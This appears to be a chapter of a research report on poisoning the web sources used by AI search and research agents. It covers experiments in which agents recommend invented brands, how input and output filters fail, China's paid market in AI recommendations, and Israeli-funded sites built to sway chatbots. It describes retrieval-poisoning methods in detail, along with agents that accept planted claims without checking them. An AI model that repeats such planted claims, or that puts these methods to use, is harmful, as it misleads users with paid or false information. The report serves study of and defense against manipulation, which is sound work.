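The Cornell researchers tried three kinds of defense. The first blocked all eight user-generated sites, and they tested it on Co-STORM with all 176 questions. The block kept text planted on those sites from reaching the agent, but the agent ran no extra searches to replace the blocked pages. On average, the pages it retrieved per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2, and citations fell from 14.9 to 12.9.

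The abstract says that blocking editable sites degrades the reports, although the measured loss was tiny. The average quality score from an automatic grader fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, and a measure of variety among the sources fell from 0.604 to 0.585. The researchers argue, reasonably, that such scores mostly reflect how well the language model writes. The scores would hardly change if a report lost first-hand experience, which is often what someone asking about a dating app wants. A block also misses editable sites that aren't on the list. Still, for questions with good official sources, the small drop in scores suggests that blocking is a precaution that does little harm to the reports.

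Input filtering checks each retrieved text before the agent uses it. The researchers tried three automatic measures of how predictable a text is to a language model. Such measures can catch attacks that use garbled strings of characters, which are very unpredictable. Here the planted sentences were more predictable than genuine Reddit comments, so a filter that removed unpredictable text would have removed the genuine comments and kept the advertisement. Removing the most predictable text instead would not have helped much, because the best measure could tell a planted excerpt from a genuine one only 67.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

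A second language model could judge each text instead. The researchers calculated that this would increase the number of model calls by 7% to 11% if it covered only user-generated pages, and by 33% to 61% if it covered every page. They did not report how accurate this method would be.

For the output filter, they compared each manipulated report with a clean report on the same question. The average similarity was 0.86 to 0.89, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. Clean reports on different questions from the same cluster had a similarity of 0.72 to 0.80. The planted recommendation changed only a sentence or two, so the manipulated report did not stand out.

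This comparison may make the output filter look somewhat worse than it is. The clean pairs would be less alike because they answered different questions, while each manipulated report was paired with a clean report on the same question. Two clean runs of the same question would have been a fairer baseline. But a company would rarely have a clean report to compare with, and overall similarity is a poor way to find one false name. Looking up every recommended product might work better.

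### Asking agents to verify what they read

Other studies have tested that idea on newer agents. For *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026), Bi, Wang and colleagues built a closed collection of 72,039 real web pages and added 770 planted ones about invented brands. Ten agents each answered 120 shopping questions. The researchers ran the test with three sets of planted pages, which ranged from plain claims to pages with ratings, certificates and other apparent support.

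In runs where the agent saw a planted claim, Claude Opus 4.8 recommended an invented brand 30% of the time when the claims were plain and 52% of the time when they had apparent support. GPT-5.6 did so in 33% and 47% of such runs. Newer models are therefore still open to this kind of manipulation, though these rates can't be compared directly with those for the Cornell agents.

Bi and colleagues used two models to compare repeated searching with a single search of the same pages. The agents that kept searching recommended fewer invented brands, but they were hardly better at recognizing why the evidence was bad, and their answers were mostly no more useful.

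A prompt warning the agents about manipulation also helped some of them. Claude's rates of recommending the invented brands fell to 17% for plain claims and 33% for supported ones, but GPT-5.6 still recommended them in 33% and 43% of runs. Across all ten agents, the warning raised the share of runs in which an agent looked up a brand and read independent evidence from about 2% to only 17%, so agents usually accepted or rejected the brand without checking it. The warning also made all ten agents' answers less useful and increased the text they processed by about a quarter.

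Agents can fail to check a claim even when the evidence against it is available. *DRNOISE* (2026) gave agents 100 tasks, such as working out from business records which supplier had met two conditions. Two separate sets of records led to the right answer, but no document stated it. The researchers added one ordinary-looking document that stated a wrong answer. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 82% to 16%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 96% to 26%. Prompting the agents to verify claims recovered some of the lost accuracy, but not all of it. The design favors the false document because it states an answer in one sentence, while the agent has to piece together the correct answer from the records.

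*DRNOISE* includes a simple model of why a larger search budget may not help. Suppose disproving a claim takes *m* steps, and before each step the agent stops with probability *s* because it already has an answer. In the worst case, the chance that it accepts the false answer is

P(false answer) = 1 − (1 − *s*)^*m*

If an agent has a 20% chance of stopping at each step, the chance that it stops within five steps is 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%. Raising its limit from ten searches to a hundred doesn't help if it stops before the tenth.

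*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) uses a second agent to check each claim after the report is finished, because agents can spot misleading claims when they examine them one at a time. But the second agent has to search the same contaminated sources as the first, so it may find no page denying that an invented product exists.

An attacker can also influence the research without making claims that look like advertising. In 3,520 simulated runs, Luo and colleagues planted pages that introduced a made-up standard for comparing products. The agents adopted the standard and made the attacker's product their top pick in 16% to 28% of reports. Ordinary GEO text and hidden commands almost never achieved this with the same number of planted pages. Filters for hidden commands missed the attack because it contained none, and instructions to verify claims reduced its success but made the reports less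 useful. Labels recording the source of each piece of information worked without lowering quality, but stopped working once the researchers spread the made-up standard across several websites.

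## The fake Apollo-9 wristband and China's market in AI recommendations

Cornell's invented products appeared only in simulated reports, but in March 2026 China's state broadcaster, CCTV, showed that a fake smart wristband called Apollo-9 had appeared in the answers of working chatbots. The demonstration was part of a gala that exposes business misconduct every March 15, World Consumer Rights Day. CCTV also interviewed companies that sell places in AI answers, and regulators have since fined two companies in this trade.

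### What the broadcast showed

An industry insider bought a program called the Liqing GEO Optimization System from an online shop and entered the details of a fictitious wristband, whose supposed features included sensors based on quantum entanglement. The software soon produced more than ten promotional articles, with invented user comments and a rating that put the wristband first in its industry. It then posted articles through accounts the insider had already opened on self-publishing platforms.

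Huanqiu's *3·15 Gala: Are AI Models Being “Poisoned”?* carries CCTV's own text, which describes two tests.

| | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Articles published | 2 | 11 more (8 "expert reviews", 2 "industry rankings", 1 "user review") |
| Time | Two hours after publication | After three days of publishing |
| Question | What the Apollo-9 is like | Which smart health wristband to buy |
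| Result | One model described it and repeated the false claims | Two models recommended it, near the top of their lists |

Reports differ on whether the trick took hours or days because there were two tests. City News Service's *Faked Data Fools AI* (2026) matches the broadcast: after two hours, the model answered a question that named the product, but the recommendations came only after three days of publishing. Cheng's *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (2026) merges the two tests, saying that two models recommended the wristband within hours of more than a dozen articles going online.

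The first question was as narrow as the one about hot-dog-eating journalists, and CCTV says the model relied on a single article. The second result is more surprising, because the model could have recommended real wristbands instead. When the Fudan researchers asked shoppers' questions about their invented keyboard, only about 9% of the answers cited one of their nine posts. But CCTV didn't name the models or the platforms, or say how many models the insider tried and how often. A television crew can also choose which attempts to broadcast, so the demonstration doesn't show how often the method succeeds.

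The insider said that many articles from varied angles work best because the model can check them against each other. The demonstration can't confirm this because the second test used more articles but also gave search engines more time to index the first two.

The articles CCTV described made ordinary false claims and did not rely on hidden instructions, so this was retrieval poisoning, not prompt injection. The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, describes AI poisoning as embedding hidden instructions, which does not fit this case.

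### What the vendors sell

A vendor surnamed Wang told CCTV that Wang's company had served more than 200 clients in a year and could get a client into the top three on any AI platform. Wang also said that the models change every week, so clients need a constant supply of new articles. These are sales claims, and the company charges by the quarter, so it benefits if clients believe they need ongoing service.

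Vendors quoted prices far above the $14 that the Fudan researchers paid. Three-month subscriptions on Chinese shopping sites cost 3,600 to 32,800 yuan ($520 to $4,765), according to the China Media Project. *China's Annual CCTV Consumer Rights Show Uncovers AI Ad Tricks*, by Lv, describes a vendor that charged 3,600 yuan per quarter for one keyword and promised that the client would appear in several models' recommendations within seven working days. Reporters for National Business Daily's *What Is Generative Engine Optimization?* (2026) interviewed nine vendors. When they asked one how it could guarantee first place, it talked about its large corporate clients instead of answering.

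Beijing Youth Daily's *The Information Contest Behind an AI Recommendation* (2026) explains how vendors show that they have delivered. They ask a chatbot the same question before and after the work. If the brand is missing from the first answer and appears in the second with the desired description, the vendor has met the basic terms. This is weak evidence, because answers vary between runs. A brand that appears in 20% of answers will turn up at least once in ten attempts 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰), so a vendor who keeps asking can nearly always get a screenshot that includes the brand.

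Many buyers are small or new brands that can't afford advertising on the big platforms and models rarely mention unprompted. Makers of health devices, therapy products and cosmetics are also eager buyers, because their profit margins are high and product standards are loose. False recommendations could be especially harmful in these markets.

Estimates of the market's size differ too much to be useful. Lv cites a research firm that valued China's GEO market at 34.9 billion yuan in 2025. Jungco (2026), in *China Probe*, cites 250 million yuan for the same year, about 140 times smaller. The two firms probably counted very different kinds of work.

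### Answers for investors

In August, Caixin Global reported that some listed companies use the same services to influence investors. A GEO executive said that companies, their public-relations firms and GEO vendors meet before an earnings release. The vendor checks how chatbots currently answer questions investors are likely to ask, then writes material that supports the company's preferred account and publishes it where the engines look for sources. Clients also use the service to make bad news less prominent or to spread damaging claims about competitors. It costs about 50,000 yuan per quarter, or 20,000 to 30,000 yuan per month.

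The vendors guarantee that 80% to 90% of investors who ask an AI about the earnings will see the client's version. They probably can't know this, since outsiders can't see what investors ask or which answers they get. The promised share is also far higher than the 37% of answers that cited the Fudan team's posts about a protocol with no competition. Even if the guarantee were accurate, it wouldn't show that anyone had traded on such an answer.

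The timing favors the vendor because few independent articles about a company's results exist just after an earnings release. Even a query about a large company can briefly have few sources to draw on. The official filing is available, but an investor who only reads the chatbot's summary may never open it. Caixin's experts recommend comparing several AI tools, which should help somewhat, but a vendor can publish on the websites that each tool uses.

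### Why firms manipulate even when it hurts them all

Li, who runs the company behind the Liqing software, told CCTV that every business likes this kind of poisoning and hopes that only its rivals will refrain from it. *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (Hu, 2025) models this situation as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, each firm earns more if it manipulates the search engine, whether or not the other does, but both earn less when both manipulate it than when neither does.

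In Hu's model, two firms sell interchangeable products and decide in each period whether to manipulate the search engine. An attempt costs money and succeeds with some probability. If both firms succeed in the same period, the market shrinks because users lose trust in the conflicting or poor answers.

An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Two wristband makers share a market worth 100,000 yuan a month. Manipulation costs 5,000 yuan and succeeds 80% of the time. A firm that succeeds alone takes the whole market. If both succeed, the market shrinks by three quarters and they share the rest. If both fail, they share the full market. The table gives each firm's average monthly profit in thousands of yuan.

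| | Firm B refrains | Firm B manipulates |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A refrains** | A: 50, B: 50 | A: 10, B: 85 |
| **Firm A manipulates** | A: 85, B: 10 | A: 21, B: 21 |

If B refrains, A earns 85 by manipulating and 50 by refraining. If B manipulates, A earns 21 by manipulating and 10 by refraining. Both firms therefore manipulate and earn 21 each, although each would earn 50 if both refrained.

Repetition can change this. Suppose each firm refrains until the other manipulates, and then manipulates forever. A firm that breaks the peace gains 35 in the first month and loses 29 in every later month. Let *δ* be the value today of one yuan earned next month. Restraint holds if

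35 ≤ 29 × *δ* / (1 − *δ*), which means *δ* ≥ 35/64 = 0.55

In the model, firms therefore refrain from manipulation when they care enough about future profits. Restraint is easier to sustain when manipulation is expensive or when the market shrinks sharply as answers get worse. An established brand might meet these conditions, but the seller of a fake wristband, who plans to disappear after a few months, has little future profit to lose.

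Hu's least obvious result is that a partial defense can encourage manipulation. The next table shows the same example with a lower success rate. Amounts are in thousands of yuan.

| Success rate | Gain from manipulating first | Monthly loss once both manipulate | *δ* needed for restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 35 | 29 | 0.55 |
| 50% | 20 | 14.4 | 0.58 |
| 20% | 5 | 6.5 | 0.43 |
| 10% | 0 | 5.4 | 0 |

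A defense that cuts the success rate of manipulation from 80% to 50% makes restraint slightly harder to sustain. The gain from cheating falls, but the damage from a permanent fight falls faster, which weakens the threat of retaliation. Only a much stronger defense makes manipulation unattractive. Hu also finds conditions in which capping the success rate barely changes the incentive to manipulate.

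The model assumes that each firm can see whether the other manipulated. Real firms see only the answers, and a rival may rise because it published a better page. Hu notes that this uncertainty would make mutual restraint harder to maintain. The model also leaves out the vendors, who can sell to both firms and earn more when the manipulation continues.

Experiments provide some evidence of the shared loss. In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) tested text designed to make a model prefer one product or plugin over others. A single manipulator gained, but when several competed, all the products ranked lower and the plugins lost traffic overall. This is worse than in C-SEO Bench, where the gains only shrank toward zero.

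### Fines and filters since March

The AI companies at first played down the problem. ByteDance said its chatbot Doubao was unaffected, and Alibaba said such systems didn't affect the core reasoning of its Qwen model, according to Cheng. Alibaba's answer doesn't address the problem, since a model that reasons correctly from a false page can still reach a false conclusion. In the Fudan experiment, Doubao cited the planted posts in 86% of its answers about the invented protocol.

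Jungco reported that more than ten GEO firms had signed a convention promising better content and no manipulation of algorithms. But by June, Beijing Youth Daily found that the trade had continued and that the publicity had made it better known. Vendors had changed their vocabulary and now offered "source management" or help making models describe a brand accurately.

In April, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, began a campaign against AI abuses, including data poisoning and missing labels on AI-generated content. *First Phase of the Campaign Against AI Abuses* (Cyberspace Administration of China, 2026), published in July, reports action against more than 14,000 AI products and 26,000 accounts, and the removal of over 6 million pieces of illegal content. These totals cover every kind of abuse in the first phase, including unregistered models, so they don't show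 how much GEO work the regulator stopped. The second phase, whose targets include false information and paid posters, was under way by early September, according to *Second Phase of the Campaign Against AI Abuses* (Liu Junling, 2026).

The China Media Project notes that officials had begun to use "poisoning" for ideological threats before the gala aired. Four days before the gala, the senior political adviser Miao Wei listed "model poisoning" in the *People's Daily* among the dangers of AI, alongside "value infiltration", a phrase associated with hostile Western forces. The project argues that real harm to consumers can help justify excessive controls, and that the Chinese state itself builds political bias into the country's models.

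Two local regulators have fined GEO vendors. In the first case, in Beijing's Chaoyang district, the vendor had manipulated answers about itself. *Baifu Technology Fined 50,000 Yuan* (Yang Liang, 2026) reports that the company had published articles claiming a rating of 99.6, a 49% market share and a 99% renewal rate. It had adapted these numbers from competitors' advertising and spread them through media brokers to improve its position in AI searches. Inspectors also found six award plaques that the company had bought for 2,400 yuan. The company had served only 27 companies and couldn't prove its claims about their results.

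Baifu accepted the penalty and apologized in late June. It said it had served more than a thousand clients since 2017 and that the case concerned only its own advertising. The two client counts may cover different services, but the case shows that a vendor's figures can be very unreliable.

The second case came in October. According to IT Home's *Shenzhen GEO Vendor Fined 50,000 Yuan* (2026), a small company had tested what kinds of answers the models preferred, invented industry ratings and posted them on several social platforms. Its fine was also 50,000 yuan, about $7,250.

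Fines raise the cost of manipulation in Hu's model, but the chance of getting caught matters as much as the size of the fine. In the wristband example, a lone manipulator would stop gaining only if its costs, including expected fines, reached 40,000 yuan a month. With a 50,000-yuan fine and 5,000 yuan in other monthly costs, the regulator would have to catch the firm in 70% of the months it manipulated (5,000 + 0.7 × 50,000 = 40,000). Two published fines fall far short of that level of enforcement.

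AI companies have announced filters. Caixin reported that Tencent's Yuanbao has several layers of filtering and that Qwen has an experimental fact-checking feature. On October 17, DeepSeek opened its own search service to developers and said that the service filters out GEO manipulation and low-quality AI text. In *Not Much Time Left for GEO*, Xun Kong (2026) notes that announcing a filter doesn't prove that it recognizes every manipulation, but argues that better checking would destroy the part of the GEO trade that depends on models' poor judgment.

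### Which rules apply, and what they miss

China had no specific regulations for GEO services in March, but several general laws apply. GALA's *Regulating AI Marketing in China*, an overview by advertising lawyers, lists the main ones. The Advertising Law bans false claims and requires advertisers to make their ads recognizable as ads. The Anti-Unfair Competition Law covers fabricated transactions and damage to a competitor's reputation, and consumer law protects the right to truthful information. Rules from 2023 make companies that offer generative AI to the public responsible for lawful and truthful output.

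The Shenzhen regulator classed the invented ratings as false promotion under Article 9 of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law and Article 8 of the provisional rules on online competition. Chen Bing and Zhu Jiayi (2026), competition-law scholars at Nankai University, explain in *Clarifying the Line Between GEO “Optimization” and “Poisoning”* that this route is the easiest because a regulator has to show that the promotion was false or misleading, but not that an AI repeated it or that a consumer believed it.

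It is harder to prove that a vendor unlawfully disrupted an AI service by technical means, because an engine that cites a false page may still be working normally in the legal sense. Chen Bing and Zhu Jiayi recommend combining repeated tests over time with publishing records, since a single answer can't show what caused it. IT Home reports that the Beijing regulator thought Baifu's invented figures had interfered with AI search products. Chen and Zhu's reading would make the figures punishable as false promotion even without that finding.

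The client, the vendor and the AI company can all be responsible. A client that orders invented ratings would usually bear the main responsibility, but a vendor that knowingly helps can't excuse itself by saying it only supplied technology. Chen Bing and Zhu Jiayi think an AI company should be neither automatically liable for every source it cites nor automatically exempt.

The biggest gap concerns promotion that is selective but true. A company can pay for dozens of articles that praise one real advantage of its product and leave out the drawbacks. Each article may be accurate, but the answer an engine builds from them is one-sided. The two scholars say that repeatedly publishing true information is not illegal in itself, and that regulators would have to judge whether the campaign as a whole misled people. Google's spam rule is broader on this point because it can apply even when the content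 is true.

Labels don't solve this problem either. China requires labels on AI-generated content, but these labels don't show who paid for it. The duty to identify advertising applies more directly. A vendor could comply by marking its article as an advertisement, but the engine may drop that mark when it summarizes the page, leaving the user with no sign that the recommendation was paid for. The engine's operator wasn't paid for the recommendation and may not know that anyone else was.

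## Israel's contract with Clock Tower X

The Chinese vendors sold businesses places in AI answers. In September 2025, the Israeli government bought similar work from Clock Tower X, the Ohio company of Brad Parscale, who managed Donald Trump's 2020 campaign. Israel hired the company to run publicity in the United States that included websites meant to influence chatbots. The contract is public because the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), a 1938 law, requires people who do political or publicity work for a foreign government to register with the US Justice Department, file their contracts and label what they distribute. The filings show what Israel ordered but not whether it worked, and journalists who tested the engines got mixed results.

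### What Israel ordered

Clock Tower X drafted the contract on August 27, 2025, according to Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine about US foreign policy. YAC News' *DOJ filings show Israel's $46.5m Parscale contract included a plan* (2026) dates the signing to September 8. Parscale registered the company on September 18, just within the ten days the law allows.

The contract's stated purpose was a nationwide campaign against antisemitism. Israel's foreign ministry works through the government's advertising agency, which hired Havas Media, part of a French advertising group. Havas's German branch pays Clock Tower X, one of at least seven US subcontractors that have registered to work for Israel through Havas.

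One clause calls for the "deployment of websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations." GPT is the type of language model behind ChatGPT. The clause appears to mean that Clock Tower X would publish pages to make chatbots present subjects as Israel prefers, though "GPT framing results" isn't a standard term. The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT* reports that Parscale confirmed the company was using its websites to influence search results and chatbots. The contract also provides for monthly search-optimization campaigns using MarketBrew AI, software that predicts how search engines will rank a page.

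Most of the other terms concern ordinary publicity. According to *Israel’s New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches, and ChatGPT* (Shaw, 2025), Clock Tower X had to produce at least 100 original videos, graphics, audio pieces and texts a month, along with 5,000 variations of them, and tailor 80% of this material to young users of platforms such as TikTok. It also promised to show paid advertisements 50 million times a month and to place its messages with Salem Media Group, a conservative broadcaster where Parscale is an executive.

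### The $46.5 million and the chatbots' share of it

The payments come from three sets of filings.

| Filing | Amount | How the payments break down |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $6 million | $1.5 million a month for four months |
| December 2025 | $9 million | $6 million lump sum and $3 million for advertising |
| June 2026 | $31.5 million | $4.5 million a month from April to October 2026, all labeled "Digital Advertising" |

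Together they total $46.5 million, the figure in most news reports. That is correct only if the December agreement was separate from the first one. Poulson, in *Israel expanded propaganda contract with Trump's former campaign manager*, and Shaw (2026), in *How Trump’s Former Digital Guru Is Shaping AI Narratives About Iran*, both describe it as an increase from $6 million to $9 million, which would make the total $40.5 million. The Washington Examiner's account fits a separate agreement better, because it describes a new lump sum after the earlier monthly payments.

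None of this gives a price for influencing chatbots. In the June filing, Clock Tower X (2026) described its work only as strategic communications, planning and media services, and the filing's payment schedule has no line for websites or AI. The first contract capped the average price of advertisements at $2 per thousand showings, so the promised 50 million showings would cost at most $100,000 a month (50,000 × $2). Havas was paying 15 times that maximum, and Parscale's company had agreed to match Havas's payments. The reported terms don't specify how much of the rest was for videos, staff, websites or additional advertising.

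News reports describe nearly the same sum as paying for very different activities. Democracy Now!'s *Trump’s Former Campaign Manager Working to Influence How AI Chatbots Talk* (2026) presents the $46.5 million as the cost of a project aimed at chatbots. The headline of Ynet's *$45 million for AI text messages* (2026) links the money to phone messages. That article summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation, which found that Israel's campaign also paid for advertising in conservative media and approaches to celebrities. Time found that Parscale had built a paid network of influencers, according to Ynet's *Israel hired Trump’s former digital guru to sway MAGA over Iran deal* (2026). The websites may have cost a small part of the total, since text is cheap to produce and the company used its own domains.

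### Websites with few human readers

By spring 2026, Clock Tower X had at least 11 websites, each with its own subject. Econora covers trade between the United States and Israel, Allyvia argues that the alliance benefits Americans, Paxpoint presents Israel as a country seeking peace, and Fact Signal disputes accusations against Israel. The network began publishing articles defending the war within days of the US and Israeli attack on Iran in late February, and a new site called Truth About Iran joined it. The filings from those weeks contain hundreds of pages of articles.

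Most of the sites average a few hundred visitors a month, according to the Quincy Institute's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots How to Talk*. Around the start of 2026, Poulson found that the most popular video on the company's main YouTube channel had about 8,900 views, and that the company's video on Allyvia's homepage had 364. The clause about GPT is much stronger evidence than the low traffic that the company wrote the sites for machines, because new advocacy sites often have few readers.

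The company's method closely follows that of a commercial GEO campaign. A GEO consultant usually begins by checking how engines describe the client. Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) reports that Parscale concluded AI platforms relied mainly on sources critical of Israel. Market Brew, which makes the software and in which Parscale's firm invests, then worked out what content the platforms were most likely to use. The team wrote pages to match, built a simulated AI platform and checked whether it used them. It concluded that platforms favor well-sourced text with a factual tone and a tight structure.

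This is close to what Aggarwal and colleagues recommended in 2023, and it has the same weakness. A simulated platform can show which of two pages it ranks higher, but the result applies to Perplexity or ChatGPT only if the simulation ranks pages as they do. An accurate simulation would be difficult to build, since Chen and Koudas found that standard measures of relevance explained little of ChatGPT's ranking.

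Market Brew's founder, Scott Stouffer, told Axios that nobody can persuade an AI system directly, and that the aim is to make facts "eligible to be part of" the conversation. His description covers only retrieval, but the contract also promises to affect how chatbots frame their answers.

Clock Tower X keeps publishing as its contract continues. The U.S. Department of Justice lists 16 filings of the firm's promotional material for July 2026, about one every two days. Some contain website articles, such as Clock Tower X's *The U.S.-Israel Partnership Is One of America’s Smartest Strategic Investments* (2026), which Econora published on July 17. Other filings have little to do with chatbots, such as one from August that consists of banners with a four-word slogan (Clock Tower X, 2026). The number of filings therefore doesn't show how many pages were planted.

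Clock Tower X's approach is in one respect harder than that of the Chinese vendors, who post on platforms that engines already cite. The Fudan team's self-hosted site earned no citations in its one-week test, but Clock Tower X has had more than a year. The Salem agreement could also put its messages on well-known conservative websites, though none of the published tests checked whether engines cite those sites.

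### Four tests by journalists

Parscale's team told Axios that popular AI systems were using information from the sites, but declined to release any data. The best public evidence of success is an analysis that the news site Drop Site published in July 2026. Correio do Brasil published a Portuguese version, *Israel investe milhões para influenciar respostas de IA sobre Gaza* (2026). The table compares Drop Site's two question tests with those by Axios and the Washington Examiner.

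| Tester | Engines | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios | ChatGPT | Israel and Hamas, in wording taken from one of the sites | No citation of the network |
| Washington Examiner | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude | Various prompts | No citation of the network |
| Drop Site | Perplexity | Whether closer military cooperation with Israel benefits the US | "Yes", with Allyvia as the top source |
| Drop Site | Perplexity, Copilot, Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini | The latest news from Paxpoint | Three of the five mentioned Israel's role |

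Drop Site also found Microsoft's Copilot citing the network. Its findings are consistent with those of Axios and the Washington Examiner, which had tested different engines from the ones that cited the sites in ordinary answers. They had also run their tests months earlier, when search engines had had less time to index the pages.

Perplexity's answer shows that a page the Israeli government paid for can become the leading source on a question of US policy. Drop Site reported only one answer to that question, which isn't enough to estimate how often this happens or to compare it with the rates from the Fudan experiments.

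US military cooperation with Israel is a broad subject that governments, newspapers and research institutes have written about for decades. But the question's wording favored Allyvia. Asking whether cooperation is "beneficial" is likely to retrieve pages about its benefits, which Allyvia exists to describe. A fairer test would also have asked whether cooperation harms the United States. If Perplexity had answered yes to both questions, the wording would explain its answers more than Allyvia would.

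The test also lacked a baseline. Unlike the claims in Germain's hot-dog post, Perplexity's "yes" could have come from elsewhere, such as statements by US officials or its model's training data. The citation shows that the engine retrieved the page, but the page's effect on the answer is unknown.

Measuring that effect would take many more questions. Let *p*₁ be the share of answers that say yes when the engine can't use the site, and *p*₂ the share when it can. For the usual standard of reliability (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), the number of answers needed in each condition is about

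*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Detecting a rise in the share from 50% to 60% would take about 385 answers with the site and 385 without it (7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01). Outsiders can't delete a page from Perplexity's index, but they could have collected answers before the sites went online.

Opinion polls can't measure the campaign's effect, because chatbots are one small influence on public opinion among many and the polls can't show what would have happened without the campaign. Axios cites Pew surveys in which the share of Americans with an unfavorable view of Israel rose from 53% to 60% in a year, and Ynet describes frustration in Jerusalem with Parscale's results.

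### Copies in a training archive

Drop Site also looked for the sites in Common Crawl, a nonprofit web archive that many AI developers use for training. The reporters had the model Claude Fable count how often the sites appeared in the monthly collections, then checked a sample by hand. They found that Common Crawl had begun archiving the network early in 2026.

This finding is limited evidence that the articles influenced any model. Drop Site notes that the archive supplied about 80% of the tokens in the training data for GPT-3 (2020), but developers now disclose little about the data they use. A developer could have trained on any page in the archive but may have filtered it out, and a model trained on a few hundred of these articles among billions of pages may have retained nothing from them. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit of a pro-Kremlin network in the same archive,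 therefore treats presence there as early evidence and also looks for signs that models absorbed the text.

The archive doesn't confirm the Perplexity result either, because training and retrieval are separate ways for a site to influence an answer. Drop Site is right that influence through training would be harder to notice, because the answer would not link to the site. A tester could detect it by switching off search and comparing models trained before and after the sites appeared.

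The evidence shows only that at least two engines have cited the sites and that the sites' pages are available for training. The disinformation experts who reviewed the analysis for Drop Site went further, concluding that the campaign was working, and the article adds that tens of millions of Americans are increasingly likely to receive manipulated answers.

### A disclosure that readers of the answer may not see

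Parscale says the company has hidden nothing. "You didn't 'uncover' anything," he told the Washington Examiner, pointing out that the FARA filings disclose the websites. Every site has a footer identifying its material as "distributed by Clock Tower X LLC on behalf of the State of Israel." Parscale also denies running a foreign influence campaign and argues that it is ethical to make sure AI systems have accurate information when so many people rely on them.

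The first part of this defense is largely correct. Poulson, a critic of the campaign, also found the footer on every site. Anyone who scrolls to the bottom of Allyvia can learn who paid for it, while most of the planted pages in the Chinese market don't give visitors that information.

But Clock Tower X wrote the sites for software that relays their content to people, and the label can be lost at several points. A program that extracts the main text of a page may discard the footer. If the engine splits the page into passages and keeps those closest to a question about military cooperation, it will probably leave out an unrelated legal notice. Even when the label reaches the model, the model may omit it from the summary. The reader then sees a link to Allyvia, a name that doesn't identify the site's owner.

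Drop Site measured part of this loss in its Paxpoint test. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini mentioned that the site was part of an Israeli campaign, while Perplexity and Copilot did not. The test was easy because the question was about the site itself, so a description of the site was relevant to the answer. A site's owner is less relevant to an answer when the site is one source among ten.

Perplexity spokesperson Beejoli Shah told Drop Site that the product cites and links to many sources so that people can read them and reach their own conclusions. A reader who clicks a link and scrolls down would see the label, but the search data that Tian and colleagues cite suggest that very few readers do this.

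Anthropic told the Washington Examiner that Claude's sources can vary because it relies on other companies' infrastructure to search the web. The company said it regularly reviews cases in which Claude shows users low-quality sources and tries to make such cases less likely. Google declined to comment, and OpenAI did not respond.

FARA requires the agent who distributes material for a foreign government to label it. An answer engine that finds the page in a search, without payment or instructions from Israel, doesn't appear to be such an agent. Clock Tower X can therefore meet the requirement on its own pages without Perplexity's readers ever seeing the label.

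Engines could fix much of this with little effort. The footers follow a standard wording that software can recognize, and the Justice Department publishes the filings that name the websites. Wen and colleagues proposed warning readers about sources with clear commercial signals, and a registered agent's label is a very clear signal. Warnings based on these labels would miss governments that break the law by hiding their role. That is a reason to look for hidden campaigns too, but it doesn't justify dropping a label that is already on the page.

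### The Hanover Institute

A second Israeli-funded project, the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, appeared in August 2026. The American marketing company Piro runs it for Israel's government advertising agency, though it looks like a think tank. Politico first reported on it. According to 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results*, the institute published more than 100 articles in less than a month. None has a named author, and every headline is a question about Israel, antisemitism or the Palestinians.

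404 Media ran three of the articles through Pangram, an AI-detection tool, which classified everything except the bibliographies as machine-written. The articles name real sources but don't link to them. The site also has an llms.txt file, meant to make a website easier for language models to read. The file is evidence that Hanover intended to reach language models, but weaker evidence that it succeeded, since Google considers such files unnecessary. Piro openly sells a service called AI Story Optimization, which maps the pages that models read and scores how much each one shapes their answers. *Israel's flailing chatbot army* (2026), an article in +972 Magazine, describes both Piro and Clock Tower X as working in GEO.

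Hanover's budget is easier to separate from spending on other publicity. Havas's documents include a $900,000 invoice from April for work such as scriptwriting and social media production. The Jerusalem Post describes an additional $100,000 work order from July, titled "Fact-Based Content Initiative", and Novara Media's *Israel Is Trying to Game ChatGPT Results About Gaza and the IDF* (2026) gives the same figure for the article campaign. If the order paid only for the first hundred or so articles, each cost nearly $1,000, compared with about $1 for each post the Fudan researchers bought. The Israeli order also covered strategy, research and distribution planning, so the comparison exaggerates the difference in writing costs.

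Early evidence of citation is slightly broader for Hanover than for Clock Tower X. CTech, an Israeli technology news site, reports that Politico found ChatGPT and Perplexity citing Hanover articles in answers about Gaza, anti-Zionism and antisemitism. These are among the most heavily covered subjects on the web, so a lack of other pages can't explain the citations. Hanover's use of questions as headlines may have helped by matching what people type, although Chen and Koudas found no such effect on ChatGPT. CTech doesn't report how often the chatbots cited Hanover or give a baseline, so its account can't establish whether the articles changed the answers or only appeared among their sources.

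Hanover gives much the same defense as Parscale. It says on its website that a finding should be judged by its sources, that naming the researchers would expose them to harassment, and that a notice at the foot of every page names the company responsible. Piro has also filed copies of the articles with the Justice Department. But Hanover's name, unlike Allyvia's, gives readers a reason to trust a claim when an answer engine attributes it to an "Institute for Public Policy", and the engine may leave out the notice that names the company.

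In September, Thakker (2026), in *Israel Is Funding AI Chatbot Propaganda*, reported on yet another Israeli-funded website that appeared to target chatbots.

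## The sanctioned Russian outlet R-FBI in chatbot answers

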